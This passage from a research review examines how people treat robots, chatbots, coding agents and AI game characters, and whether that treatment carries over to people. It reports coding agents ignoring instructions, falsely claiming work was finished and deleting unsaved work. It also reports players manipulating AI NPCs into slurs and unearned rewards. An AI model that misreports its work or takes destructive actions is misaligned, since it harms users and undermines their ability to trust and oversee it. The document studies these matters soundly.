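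Viewers were angrier about the two-legged robot (an average of 4.19) and the humanoid (4.12) than about the spider (3.04), a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. The humanoid's more human appearance didn't make viewers angrier, but they also didn't rate the humanoid as significantly more human than the two-legged robot.

Viewers also rated how guilty they felt, presumably about watching and doing nothing, and reported more guilt over the two-legged robot than over the spider. The 2025 paper also reports more guilt over the humanoid than over the spider, but that difference wasn't significant in the paper's own comparison. Automatic analysis of webcam recordings found the most facial anger in people who watched the two-legged robot, which viewers also found the most unsettling. This suggests that unease about a robot that looks almost alive didn't make people care less about it.

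The videos came from the internet, so the robots differed in how they were treated as well as in shape. Dismantling a mechanical spider can look like an engineering test, and some viewers saw it that way: "I wondered how many legs it could lose and still move." Laughing at something while kicking it over looks like bullying whatever the victim is. A fair test would show the same person doing the same thing to each robot. Still, the spider received the most destructive treatment and provoked the least anger, which is hard to explain if people respond only to the amount of damage.

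Naggita and colleagues kept the situation more constant in a study first published in 2022 and later included as a chapter of Naggita's doctoral thesis, *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026). They asked 332 parents to watch a young woman lose a guessing game against a small humanoid robot, a smart speaker or a tablet, and to imagine that she was their child. She gave up calmly in some versions, and in others she swore at the device, shook or slammed it, or did both.

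Parents were more concerned when she was aggressive (4.15 out of 5) than when she was calm (3.02). In the aggressive versions, 72% thought the device had been mistreated, compared with 12% in the calm ones. Among parents who saw only swearing, 61% thought so. That result is relevant to chatbots because people can abuse them only in words.

Parents were no more concerned about aggression toward the humanoid robot than toward the smart speaker, a small cylinder with no face, and their sympathy for the two didn't differ significantly. They had less sympathy for the tablet. Naggita had expected the robot to rate highest in every respect, but parents rated the speaker at least as humanlike, possibly because American families were more used to talking to smart speakers.

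Humanlike form therefore raised concern in one comparison, between a spider and robots with two legs, and made no difference in others. In their meta-analysis, Zhou and colleagues found that people liked artificial partners less than human ones when the two looked different, but not when they looked the same. They did not analyse whether appearance changed prosocial or moral behaviour, because the few available studies varied too little in their results. A label may have some of the same effects as a body. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi et al. (2025) found that cooperation among 402 people playing a Prisoner's Dilemma depended on the gender the researchers assigned to a partner.

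Much of the concern was also about the attacker. Worried parents most often mentioned their child's impatience, lack of emotional control, or rudeness. One viewer of the robot videos asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" Observers can condemn cruelty to a machine because of what they think it reveals about a person, even if they believe the machine feels nothing. Their disapproval is then poor evidence of how they would feel if they kicked the robot themselves.

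### Predictions that hold up and predictions nobody has tested

Hartmann's model of game violence led to the prediction that people will treat AI agents decently unless they have a reason not to. The exploitation experiments support a weaker version of that prediction. Some people were fair to a machine at their own expense, which suggests they weren't completely indifferent to it. However, a gain of 60 cents was enough for most second players to betray an AI, but only a quarter betrayed a human for the same gain. The results also fit Hartmann's view that people respond to artificial characters much as they do to real people, but less intensely. The Japanese results are an exception, since participants in Japan didn't treat AI partners worse than human ones.

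The experiments give less support to the prediction that cues in the moment will outweigh the knowledge that an agent is artificial. Labels alone changed how people bargained, and in the 2019 experiment, knowing that a partner was a bot cancelled out the benefit of the bot's skill. These results are closer to Hartmann and Hofer's later account, in which believing that something isn't real weakens every social response to it. But partners in the economic games usually had no face or voice, and often used no words. People had little to respond to beyond moves and points, which made the games a hard test of the prediction. Cues might have more influence when the partner is a chatbot that writes fluent, apologetic sentences.

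Research has largely not tested whether people excuse their own harshness toward an agent by blaming it. The agents in the Trust and Reciprocity games had done nothing wrong, and players in the public goods game couldn't identify a member who contributed nothing. The meta-analysis suggests that people hold artificial partners less responsible than human ones, which should make this excuse harder to use. But the difference appeared mainly in online studies where participants imagined an interaction (g = −0.63). It was small and not significant in laboratory studies with a partner who responded in real time (g = −0.19, from only three studies), so someone who is actually arguing with an agent may blame it almost as readily as a person.

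These experiments also don't show whether people spare an agent that seems able to feel. The robot videos come closest, but they varied bodies instead of feelings, and viewers only watched. Yang, Li and colleagues mention older experiments in which participants could harm the robots themselves. People were less willing to switch off a robot that behaved agreeably and intelligently, and a robot's apparent intelligence affected how destructively they treated it. Those studies suggest that a machine's behaviour can make people less willing to harm it, though intelligence is closer to agency than to the capacity for pain.

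The gap in the bargaining experiment hardly changed over ten rounds. But those rounds took at most 20 minutes, and many participants may not have seen the game as a moral matter at all, so we can infer little about whether guilt fades in someone who has been swearing at a coding agent every day for a month.

Testing the remaining predictions would require experiments in which people can be cruel to a present-day AI agent in some way other than keeping money for themselves. The virtual version of Milgram's study came close, but its victim followed a script and the experimenters told participants to hurt her. Researchers could instead give people a language-model agent that sometimes fails at a task they need done, let them say whatever they like to it, and vary whether the failure is the agent's fault and whether it seems hurt by what they say. They would also need a comparison group who believe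 that the same replies come from a person. That deception is harder to justify ethically once participants start to insult the supposed person.

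## How people treat chatbots, coding agents and AI game characters in everyday use

In most conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, users are neither kind nor cruel. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classified the user's tone in almost 250,000 conversations and found that it was blunt in 81.5% of them and rude in 0.9%.

| Tone | Share of conversations | What the category covers |
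|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 81.5% | Terse commands or bare requests, with no softening words and no response to what Claude wrote |
| Neutral | 11.6% | A matter-of-fact tone without the usual courtesies |
| Polite | 5.6% | "Please", "thank you", hedged requests or appreciation |
| Rude | 0.9% | Dismissive, condescending, hostile or demeaning language toward the AI |
| Deferential | 0.4% | Excessive politeness or apology |

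The conversations are a random sample from Claude.ai between 25 April and 9 May 2026. The sample includes consumers on free and paid plans but excludes Claude Code and Anthropic's other agent products. To protect privacy, the Stanford researchers never read the conversations. They wrote questions, which a language model inside Anthropic's analysis tool Clio answered for each conversation, and Anthropic gave the researchers totals for groups of similar conversations.

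Anthropic first removed conversations that broke its usage policies, and these may have included some of the nastiest. The removed conversations made up fewer than 5% of the total, so even if all of them were rude, the rude share would stay below 6%.

The classification is a bigger source of doubt. Shao and colleagues tested each question on ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models, and reworded the questions until the model's answers matched their own. If rudeness is about as rare in WildChat, those ten conversations probably included no rude ones, so the researchers could hardly check whether the model recognises rudeness. Small errors also matter when rudeness is this rare. If the model wrongly marked one in a hundred ordinary conversations as rude, the measured share of rude conversations would be 1% even if nobody had been rude.

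Each conversation also got only one label, so someone who gave terse orders for an hour and swore once near the end may count only as blunt. Such misses could be common, because Zeng and colleagues found that insults build up over a session. Their estimate of mistreatment was also 0.90%, but the match with Claude's 0.9% is a coincidence, because they counted messages and included attempts to make the assistant break its rules.

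The high rate of bluntness is hard to interpret. Someone who types "capital of Peru" probably hasn't considered whether Claude deserves politeness. People type the same words into a search engine, and many write to close colleagues just as tersely. The study has no comparison group of people writing to a human assistant, so it can't show that users are colder to Claude than to a person. Users also engaged with Claude's work, most commonly by reworking its output substantially, often over several messages.

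The published tone figures combine all countries, so they can't show whether users in Japan are kinder to Claude than Americans are, as the economic games would suggest. Languages also express courtesy differently. Japanese does much of it through verb endings, which a model that checks for equivalents of "please" might miss.

### From conversations to people

A 0.9% rate of rude conversations could come from a few users who are always rude or from a majority who are occasionally rude. Suppose everyone has the same number of conversations. If the rude users were rude every time, they would make up 0.9% of users. But if every user had a 0.9% chance of being rude in any given conversation, about a third would have been rude at least once after 45 conversations, and about 60% after 100.

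Heavy users count for more in any percentage of conversations because they hold more of them. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. The heaviest users wrote more complex messages than occasional users and brought the chatbot more professional work. These differences were present from the start, and individual users' habits changed very little over time.

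Hicke and Tomlinson didn't measure tone, but if manners are as stable as the habits they measured, rudeness is probably concentrated among fewer people than the equal-chance calculation suggests. Stable manners would also be evidence against the prediction that harsh treatment becomes more common as guilt fades. Copilot users as a group changed about three times as much as individuals did, because newcomers differed from earlier users. A rise in rudeness across a company's logs could therefore come from new customers, even if nobody's guilt had faded.

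Surveys measure the share of people who swear at chatbots or treat them politely, and they find much higher rates of both. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* describes a survey by Tidio, a company that sells customer service chatbots, in which nearly 70% of users admitted to swearing at a chatbot out of frustration. In an earlier survey by Future, TechRadar's publisher, 67% of Americans and 71% of Britons said they were nice to AI.

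These survey answers are compatible with the Claude figures. About 6% of the Claude conversations were polite or deferential. If two thirds of users are polite people who hold a typical number of conversations, they would produce that share by being polite in about one conversation in eleven. Someone who remembers thanking a chatbot last week can honestly say in a survey that she is nice to AI, even if she typed bare commands the rest of the time or has also sworn at one. TechRadar reports that people are often rude and polite within a single conversation, which would not show up in a log that gives each conversation only one label.

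The surveys also have weaknesses. People may exaggerate their good manners, and Future's question also covered smart speakers, which people address aloud. Tidio's respondents mostly used chatbots for tasks such as technical support and billing, and a customer who can't get past a support bot to a human has more reason to swear than someone who asks Claude to edit an essay. Searchable found that a third of US users swore at or insulted chatbots in a year of messages. Tidio's figure is about twice that, but Tidio asked whether people had ever sworn at a chatbot, which covers a longer period.

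People may be polite to an AI to get something from it rather than out of kindness. Some people told TechRadar's writers that respectful prompts get better answers. In *Cracking Aegis* (2025), players who had to extract private information from an AI character used emotional rapport as one of their tactics.

### Companion chatbots

Conversations with AI companions can look far more hostile. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 30,000 screenshots of chats with companions such as Replika and Character.AI. An automatic filter found extreme harassment, violence, sexual content or talk of self-harm in 26.78% of them.

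That percentage doesn't apply to companion chats in general, because users chose the screenshots themselves and posted them on Reddit forums in 2022 and 2023. People have little reason to post a dull conversation about their day, and Chu and colleagues warn that the collection over-represents extreme exchanges. Other forum users also rewarded such posts. When a chatbot produced something violent or sexual, many of the replies were jokes or mock praise.

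The filter also flags harmful text whether or not the user is mistreating the chatbot. For example, it flags a sex scene that the two are acting out together, or a murder in a story they are both telling. It also doesn't separate ordinary erotic role-play from simulated rape, so the figures can't be used to test Young and Whitty's idea that people avoid acts they could never justify in real life. Harassment is the category closest to abuse of the chatbot.

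Users often start the harmful language in chatbot conversations, but the counts from Chu and colleagues don't support their conclusion that users overwhelmingly do. In the first message of a screenshot, harassment came from the user in 827 cases and from the chatbot in 679. Over the next three messages, the counts were 1,120 for users and 1,660 for chatbots. Sexual and violent language also came more often from users in the first message and from chatbots afterwards. Some of the chatbots' later messages may have been replies to users who had already turned hostile, but the counts don't show how many. A screenshot can also begin in the middle of a chat, so the hostility may have started before its first message.

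The chatbots played along in roughly 60 to 70% of their replies to sexual and violent messages and about 45% of their replies to harassment, and refused or deflected in fewer than 10%. These percentages are rough because a language model sorted the replies into categories, and it agreed with human judges on only 61.3% of a sample of 100. The chatbots date from 2022 and 2023, and current ones may respond differently.

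In the virtual version of Milgram's experiment, protests made some participants hesitate, but a companion that plays along doesn't protest. When a companion does object, it often does so in character, which a user may enjoy. One user told a chatbot that he had murdered its whole family, and it called him a monster and said it was very angry. Companions that get angry or cry might therefore hold the attention of trolls, who got bored with calm chatbots in *Taming Toxic Talk*. The screenshots don't show whether this happens, because half of them contain five messages or fewer.

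### Game characters that players can talk to

Language-model NPCs are the closest link between game research and AI agents. They have a body and a place in a story, like any other game character, but players can say whatever they like to them. Most evidence so far about how players use this freedom comes from news reports.

On 16 May 2025, the online shooter *Fortnite* added a Darth Vader who could talk with players. The character used Google's Gemini model and imitated the voice of the late actor James Earl Jones. According to PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025), he went live at 7 am Eastern time, and by 8:30 people were sharing a clip in which the streamer Loserfruit got him to swear and her squad laughed. About 40 minutes later, another player showed that asking Vader about British slang for cigarettes could get him to say a homophobic slur. Epic Games, the game's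 developer, announced a fix at 11:19. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) reports that players also got him to use racist slurs.

Players were being mischievous more than cruel to Vader. They wanted a famous villain to say something forbidden, and nothing in the reports suggests they wanted him to seem hurt. Much of the seemingly toxic behavior in Zeng and colleagues' logs had the same motive. Epic did design Vader to leave the squad of a player who keeps trying to make him break his rules, according to Robots Over Dinosaurs' *Fortnite players are abusing AI Darth Vader*.

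Some characters in *Where Winds Meet*, a Chinese martial arts game, are chatbots with whom players can build lasting relationships. Wccftech's *Where Winds Meet AI Chatbot NPCs Are Unironically The Game's Best Feature* reported in mid-November 2025 that players were enthusiastically testing what the characters would accept. In PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs*, a player describes convincing a character that she was pregnant with his child. All Things How, a gaming guide site, describes a player who took a guard through a drunken night, a pregnancy, demands for child support and the baby's death, until the guard broke down in grief.

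Other players used the characters for sexual role-play or to get rewards. Kotaku quotes an explicit scene between a player and his character's wife. GosuGamers' *Where Winds Meet players outsmart AI NPCs to easily get sidequest rewards* describes how players talked characters into giving them the reward for a quest they hadn't done. This resembles how people exploit AI partners in the Trust game. But players look for loopholes in scripted games too, and may have thought they were outwitting the designers.

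The guard's story is harder to explain with Hartmann's model, at least if the player meant to hurt him. The guard had done nothing to deserve blame, and no mission required the player to deceive him. In a scripted game, a designer would have written the dead baby and the grief, but here the player had to invent the story step by step. That takes patience and suggests curiosity or amusement more than anger. He may also have felt that he was writing fiction, and novelists write about children dying without feeling that they have wronged anyone. Nobody asked the player about guilt, so we don't know whether he felt none or felt some and continued.

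Reporters also choose the strangest stories. PC Gamer reported about 190,000 people playing on Steam at one time, and most of their conversations with guards presumably went unreported. All Things How's *Where Winds Meet AI chat turns NPCs into improv partners* mentions one player who manipulated an officer into accepting unpaid overtime, but also one who gently encouraged a swordsman who hated himself. The game bases reputation and weekly rewards partly on how these conversations end, so even the encouragement may have been an attempt to earn them.

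#### What player studies measure

Controlled studies would avoid this selection, but most have measured whether players like the characters. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 130 people to two versions of a game about organising a campus festival. Half typed freely to language-model characters, and the other half chose from prepared lines and got scripted replies. Those who typed felt more autonomy but found the game more mentally demanding and trusted the system less. Their overall experience wasn't significantly better.

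Users have to compose their own insults in chats, and that extra effort could help keep cruelty rare. Writing something kind takes effort too, which may be one reason Claude's users are so terse.

Part of Hsu and colleagues' game rewarded good manners, and the study didn't measure cruelty or guilt. In a task about building a relationship, each character's liking for the player started at 20 points and had to reach 100. The language model changed this score by between −5 and 15 points after each message, so players needed at least six messages. Players in such a game could give compliments for strategic reasons, as they could do good deeds in *Fallout 3*.

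*Dead Meat*, by the studio Meaning Machine, would suit research on cruelty better. Players interrogate a murder suspect however they like, so they could comfort, deceive or threaten someone who may deserve blame. Bristol Digital Game Lab's *Recap* (2025) describes tests of the game with members of the public and raises the questions of how players respond emotionally and whether recognising their partner as AI makes them less willing to engage with the subject.

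*What Good Are AI NPCs?* (2026) reports the first results from a game studio's study of its own games. Across 68 sessions with two games, 95% of participants enjoyed playing, and 75% felt that the game let them express themselves or make meaningful choices. These figures don't measure how players treated the characters. Wccftech's *Study Conducted by a Studio Making a Game With AI-Powered NPCs* notes that the studio has an interest in a good result, although the study was publicly funded, and that each person played only briefly.

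The gap in research on how players treat AI characters extends across the field. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 papers on such characters, examining how researchers build them, what they compare them with and how they keep them from producing harmful content. None of the review's ten research questions was about how players treat the characters. Only 31% of the papers described characters with long-term memory. Players can tell themselves that a character without it won't remember how they treated it.

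### Indifference in chats and kindness in games

Open cruelty seems to be rare in ordinary chatbot use, just as evil choices were rare in most counts of what players did in scripted games. But most players chose the kind option, at least on a first playthrough, whereas most Claude users were simply blunt.

Part of this difference comes from what researchers count. A request to reformat a table involves no life-or-death decision, and the user can be brief without refusing anyone mercy. Many players also overlook moral decisions that a game doesn't force on them, like whether to save the fish in *Detroit: Become Human*. Conversations with Claude may consist mostly of such moments, in which nothing prompts the user to think about how to treat it.

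The low rate of rudeness fits the decency that Hartmann's model predicts. It fits equally well with the indifference that Kjeldgaard-Christiansen's argument suggests, because people who don't care about a chatbot have little reason to insult it. The lack of courtesy seems to favour indifference only slightly, since a person can respect a colleague without thanking her for every answer. The economic games are more informative, because some participants were fair to an AI partner even when it cost them money.

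### When a coding agent fails

Users of coding agents often have reason to be annoyed. SALT-NLP reports that developers in SWE-chat pushed back against Claude Code's work or interrupted it in 50.2% of turns. The share was about the same whether developers wrote part of the code themselves or left nearly all of it to the agent.

Pushback on this scale is a normal part of the work. A language model rated each session's success from 0 to 100 and gave 87.5% of the sessions at least 50, so developers must often have pushed back in sessions that went reasonably well. Because SALT-NLP had no category for hostility, "The test still fails" and a string of obscenities about the failing test would both count as failure reports.

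In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 coding-agent sessions, more than a quarter of them from an earlier release of SWE-chat. They identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer's response showed that the agent had gone wrong. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38.33% of these episodes and misreported its own work in 22.58%, for example by saying that something was finished when it wasn't. An episode could count in both categories.

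Most failures only waste the developer's time and reduce their trust in the agent. Tang and colleagues found 11 cases of damage that was hard to reverse, including one in which an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. Among episodes with a visible resolution, the agent corrected itself without prompting in only 2.99%, while 91.49% were resolved after the developer pushed back.

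Tang and colleagues classified the agents' failures, not the developers' tone, so neither study shows how often developers insult coding agents. The sessions might also contain fewer insults than usual, because they come from developers who put their logs in public repositories, and people may swear less when colleagues and strangers can read the logs.

#### Frustration and blame

The failures in these sessions resemble what people blame each other for. A colleague who ignored a clear instruction and then said she had followed it would seem more at fault than one who had misunderstood a vague request. A user could therefore have the same excuse for mistreating a failing agent as a player has for harming a blameworthy victim in a game. But the agent's failure also frustrates the user. Frustration gives her a motive to lash out, while blame affects how she judges the outburst. A developer whose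 agent has deleted her work may be angry and also have an excuse, whereas a player who shoots at the guards of a torture camp has an excuse but needn't be angry.

In Searchable's figures from chatbot logs, 52% of hostile messages followed a failure of some kind. How strongly this suggests that failures cause hostility depends on how often chatbots fail when users stay calm. If failures came before only 10% of all messages, a user would be about ten times as likely to turn hostile after a failure as at other times. If they came before 46% of messages, roughly the rate of pushback in SWE-chat, a user would be only about 1.3 times as likely. Searchable's chatbots probably failed less often than that, since people ask them many simple questions, but the published figure doesn't include their overall failure rate.

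In the Claude conversations, most users didn't respond to failure with insults. Shao and colleagues found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of conversations. Fewer than 2% of those conversations were rude, even assuming that every rude conversation involved friction. Users actively tried to solve the problem in 78.7% of the conversations with friction, such as by supplying missing text, correcting the error or rewording the request. When Claude refused something, some users pressured it by claiming urgency or appealing to emotion, which is manipulative but meant to get the task done.

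It is unclear whether blaming Claude makes users ruder than frustration alone would. Shao and colleagues attribute 38.6% of the friction to Claude alone, 19.4% to the user alone and 42.0% to both, typically because the user gave a vague request and Claude misinterpreted it. Users can be equally frustrated in all three cases, but they have the best grounds for blaming Claude when the fault is entirely Claude's. If blame matters as it is supposed to in games, rudeness should be most common in those cases. Shao and colleagues could check this with the data Anthropic supplied, which link tone to the source of the friction.

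Guilt is harder to study from logs. An apology after an outburst would be a sign of guilt, but users who feel bad may just close the window, and some may apologise only to get the agent working again. Logs can therefore show whether blame makes people harsher, but they are only weak evidence of whether it makes them feel less guilty.

If blame does make people harsher, better agents won't necessarily get gentler treatment after each mistake. Tang and colleagues found that the overall failure rate fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of the remaining failures involved agents disobeying instructions or making false reports. Developers would then have fewer failures to get angry about, but a larger share of them would seem to be the agent's fault.

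## Whether treatment of AI carries over to treatment of people

Swearing at a coding agent could make a developer's next reply to a colleague harsher or kinder, or leave it unchanged. Psychologists call such an effect carry-over or moral spillover. In a review for the Sentience Institute, Manoli and Pauketat define moral spillover as the transfer of moral attitudes or behaviour from one setting to another.

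### Four mechanisms

Carry-over could work in at least four ways, each with its own predictions.

| Mechanism | How it works | Effect of cruelty to an AI agent | Effect of kindness to an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | The behaviour becomes a habit | Harsher to people | Kinder to people |
| Release | Venting gets rid of anger | Gentler to people | None predicted |
| Moral licensing | A good act seems to excuse a later bad one | None predicted | Harsher to people |
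| Repair | Guilt makes the person want to make amends | Kinder to people | None predicted |

Release and repair both predict that the developer will be nicer to her colleague, but only repair requires her to feel guilty. If guilt fades with repetition, as it did in the five-day game experiment, repair should stop working in people who insult agents every day. The mechanisms can also cancel each other out, so there may be two opposite effects even when a study finds no average change.

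Psychologists have tested licensing and repair mostly outside games and AI. In a typical experiment, participants do, recall or imagine something good or bad, and then get a chance to do something else. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) pooled these experiments in two meta-analyses, one for good first acts and one for bad ones.

After a bad act, people were somewhat more helpful than a control group (g = 0.27), which supports repair, the idea that people try to make up for bad acts. However, one method of correcting for unpublished results reduced the effect to about zero. Practice, the idea that repeated acts become habits, would predict that one bad act leads to another, but Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable tendency for this. Only 18 of the 132 results came from studies in which the second act was a bad one, though.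 A single act in a laboratory also can't form a habit, so the finding doesn't rule out that someone who snaps at an agent twenty times a day for a year might form one.

After a good act, licensing appeared reliably only when the second act was something bad, such as cheating (g = 0.25), and not when people had a chance to be less generous. Good acts led to more good acts only in studies where someone asked for a small favour and then a larger one (g = 0.44).

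Licensing also seems to depend on an audience. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, by Rotella, Jung and colleagues, found an effect size (g) of 0.65 when other people could see what participants did and 0.13 when nobody could. Correcting for publication bias reduced the second figure to about zero. People usually talk to chatbots alone, so thanking one probably does little to make them feel entitled to be rude to someone else.

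### Guilt in games and kindness afterwards

Some game researchers hope that guilt about virtual cruelty makes players more considerate. Players in Grizzard and colleagues' experiment with terrorists and UN soldiers also answered a questionnaire about five moral values. Those who felt more guilt put more weight on care (correlation r = 0.28) and fairness (r = 0.35), the two values that unjustified shooting violates. (r runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) Guilt did not correlate significantly with loyalty, authority or purity. Grizzard and colleagues conclude that guilt made players more sensitive to the values they had violated.

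But players who played as terrorists hardly differed from those who played as UN soldiers in how much they valued care and fairness. The researchers randomly assigned the roles but not how guilty players felt, so people who already cared about harm may simply have felt guiltier. Grizzard and colleagues point out that when Weaver and Lewis measured players' values before a game, they found almost no correlation with guilt afterwards. This makes it less likely that existing values explain the guilt, but Weaver and Lewis used a different game, in which players chose what to do. A questionnaire about values also can't show whether anyone behaved better.

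*Rated “M” for Moral* (Olah, 2024) measured behaviour by asking 297 people, after they had played a version of *Minecraft*, how much of a possible $50 raffle prize they would give to a local charity. One group could only kill villagers and livestock in the game, and the other could only feed them. Those who had killed felt guiltier, and guiltier people pledged more, but the two groups pledged about the same amount.

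The published estimates suggest that the study was far too small to detect a rise in donations caused by guilt. Killing villagers raised guilt by about half a standard deviation, and one standard deviation more guilt was associated with 0.15 standard deviations more in donations. Even if guilt caused the giving, killing villagers would raise donations by only about 0.08 standard deviations. Olah also warns that the statistical model fitted the data poorly.

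*The effect of in-game moral choices and NPCs' identities* (2025) reports an experiment that measured 300 players' attitudes toward immigrants after a game. Players who had violated care, loyalty or liberty felt guiltier, but their guilt didn't affect these attitudes. Those who had violated fairness or liberty had more negative attitudes. Practising these violations in the game could have worsened their attitudes, but players chose their own violations, and people who already disliked immigrants may have been more willing to treat characters unfairly.

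#### Freeing David

*Moral License in Video Games* (Ellithorpe, Cruz and colleagues, 2015) tested for licensing and repair in the same experiment. In it, 84 students played a mission from *Mass Effect 2* about David, an autistic man whose brother has wired him into a computer against his will. The player can free him or leave him there to help the war effort. Some students were told to win at any cost, and others to save as many individual lives as possible.

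The students then competed in a reaction game against what they thought was another participant. Each player set the other's reward for winning and the volume of the noise the other would hear after losing. The opponent was actually a computer, which always won the first round and played the student the loudest noise. Ellithorpe and colleagues measured retaliation by how much the student's settings changed in the second round. Finally, students could pledge part of a $25 gift card they might receive to the Red Cross.

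Students who felt more strongly that freeing David was right cut their opponent's reward more, though they didn't choose significantly louder noise. Students who retaliated more with noise then pledged more to charity. Ellithorpe and colleagues interpret this as a cycle in which people who feel they have done right allow themselves some aggression and then make up for it.

The evidence for the cycle is weak. The choice to free David or leave him had no significant effect on donations, either directly or through the two steps in between. Students' opinions of the choice predicted their retaliation, but this is a correlation. Someone with a strong sense of justice may want both to see David freed and to punish an opponent who seems unfair. The experiment also had no group that played without making a moral choice, so it can't show whether being good in the game made anyone more aggressive than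 usual.

### The dispute over violent games

People worried that violent games give players practice in aggression long before they worried about chatbots. In 2015, Ellithorpe and colleagues described the evidence as largely consistent, with game violence tending to go with more antisocial behaviour. Olah's review, nine years later, accepts that violent games can cause aggression but adds several qualifications:

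- Researchers seem more likely to publish results that show an effect.
- The effects are small, even compared with those of violent television.
- Any aggression after play is short-lived, and evidence of lasting effects is lacking.

Olah also cites a 2007 meta-analysis by Christopher Ferguson that found no support for the link. A different Ferguson did the work on moral acts.

The dispute is partly about what a small, brief effect means. A player who blasts an opponent with noise just after a violent game may have become a more aggressive person, or may be worked up for a few minutes. Only lasting effects would be good evidence of a habit. The longer experiment by Lengersdorff and colleagues tested for a loss of empathy and found no measurable change.

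Researchers also disagree about what causes aggression after a game. Adachi and Willoughby, whose work Olah cites, argue that competition may explain it better than violence does. Similarly, a developer whose AI agent has failed all afternoon may be short with her colleague because she is frustrated, whether or not she swore at the agent. To isolate the effect of swearing, researchers would have to give everyone the same failures and let only some people swear.

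Abuse of chatbots might have a lasting effect even if violent games do not. Shooting a soldier with a game controller is nothing like what players do to people they know, but people can type the same insult to a chatbot and to a colleague, on the same keyboard. That similarity should make it easier for a habit to transfer, but this is an inference that none of the game experiments tests.

### Seeing a mind in AI

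Guingrich and Graziano, in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* (2024), offer a reason to expect more carry-over from AI than from other technology. Their argument has three steps:

1. Humanlike looks, speech and behaviour lead people to see a mind in an AI agent, often without noticing.
2. Seeing a mind activates the schemas, or mental models, that people use when they deal with one another.
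3. Whatever people practise while those schemas are active, whether kindness or cruelty, they then do more of with other people.

The argument requires only that people respond to AI as if it were conscious, whether or not it is. Guingrich and Graziano also hope that kindness towards AI can carry over to people. A chatbot doesn't get tired or upset, so someone could use it to practise working through a conflict.

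They review good evidence for the first step. In a study of 134 people by Stein and colleagues, participants saw more of a mind in a humanoid robot than in a text chatbot, whether the researchers described the software as simple or as capable of empathy. Banks tested whether 469 people treated an agent as having a mind, and the results didn't correlate with whether they said it had one. If people can treat an agent as having a mind while denying that it has one, a user who insists that a chatbot is only software could still carry their treatment of it over to people.

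The second step is Guingrich and Graziano's own proposal. They suggest ways of testing it but don't test it themselves.

For the third step, they review a mixture of studies and conclude that practice is better supported than release, but some of the evidence is weaker than that suggests. One study they cite found that Replika users' writing style became more like the chatbot's over time. As they describe it, the change was in how users wrote to Replika, which doesn't show that users wrote differently to anyone else.

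Guingrich and Graziano reject the idea that people can release their aggression by bullying a chatbot, because research has found that venting often fails to reduce aggression and can increase it. They also discuss a proposal by Luria and colleagues to build objects for people to take their anger out on, including a cushion that vibrates when someone pokes it with a sharp tool. They conclude that bullying a chatbot would only make people more aggressive toward others. That conclusion goes too far, because one of the studies they cite found that writing about anger didn't make people less angry, but it didn't show that the writing made anything worse.

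### Shouting at a voice assistant

Some of the more worrying evidence in the review concerns children who use voice assistants. Garg and Sengupta followed 18 families for an average of 58 weeks, interviewing them and analysing recordings of their speech to the device. They report that children who gave loud commands sounded aggressive, and that this tone often "unintentionally seeps" into conversations with friends and family. One parent said their son would start shouting when he felt ignored, because Google responded to shouting and he thought his parents would too.

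The study had no comparison families without an assistant, and children shouted at their parents before smart speakers existed. The parent's explanation could also hold without the boy seeing a mind in the device, since he may have learned that shouting works and tried it elsewhere. Guingrich and Graziano could reply that children aged five to seven in the same study thought the device had feelings and thoughts. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing devices that respond to shouting with equally humanlike ones that ignore it.

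The effect might also work in the other direction. In a study by Fu and colleagues, parents worried about their children's contact with such systems but also thought the systems could reinforce politeness. This is what parents expect, not a measurement of their children's manners.

### Blaming ChatGPT before writing to an employee

Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human is AI?*, tested more directly whether treatment of a chatbot carries over to treatment of a person. They recruited Americans who supervise others at work and had them use ChatGPT for two tasks about a toy company whose product had led to health complaints. They randomly assigned participants to praise ChatGPT's answers, to blame it and say it should be ashamed, to express anger, or to stay neutral.

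Each participant then answered an email from Jamie, an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten an important product test. The rules forbade help from AI. To check, the researchers hid in white text an instruction to use the word "oblivious", which identified 19 people who had pasted the task into a chatbot. The final analysis covers 151 emails.

| Rating of the email | After blaming ChatGPT | After praising ChatGPT |
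|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | 2.21 | 1.38 |
| Hostility | 2.08 | 1.21 |
| Disappointment | 2.78 | 1.61 |

If the groups were about the same size, these differences are between 0.7 and 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for such a brief experience. They fit the practice explanation and count against release, repair and licensing. Release and repair predict gentler emails after blame, and licensing predicts harsher ones after praise.

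However, Bernays and colleagues report that neither the blame group nor the praise group differed from the neutral one. Blame may have made people harsher, praise may have made them gentler, or both. They also report no difference for people who had expressed anger at ChatGPT, although anger seems at least as close to abuse as blame does.

Blaming ChatGPT for a few minutes on instruction can't create a habit either. The instructions may have put people in a critical mood, or led them to think the study was about how to handle bad work. The study was also a poor test of repair, because participants had little reason to feel guilty about blaming ChatGPT when the researchers had told them to. Jamie had made a serious mistake, and the effect might be much weaker on an email to someone who had done nothing wrong.

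### Three weeks with a companion chatbot

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and 155 finished. Participants filled in four questionnaires and gave interviews on the first and last days.

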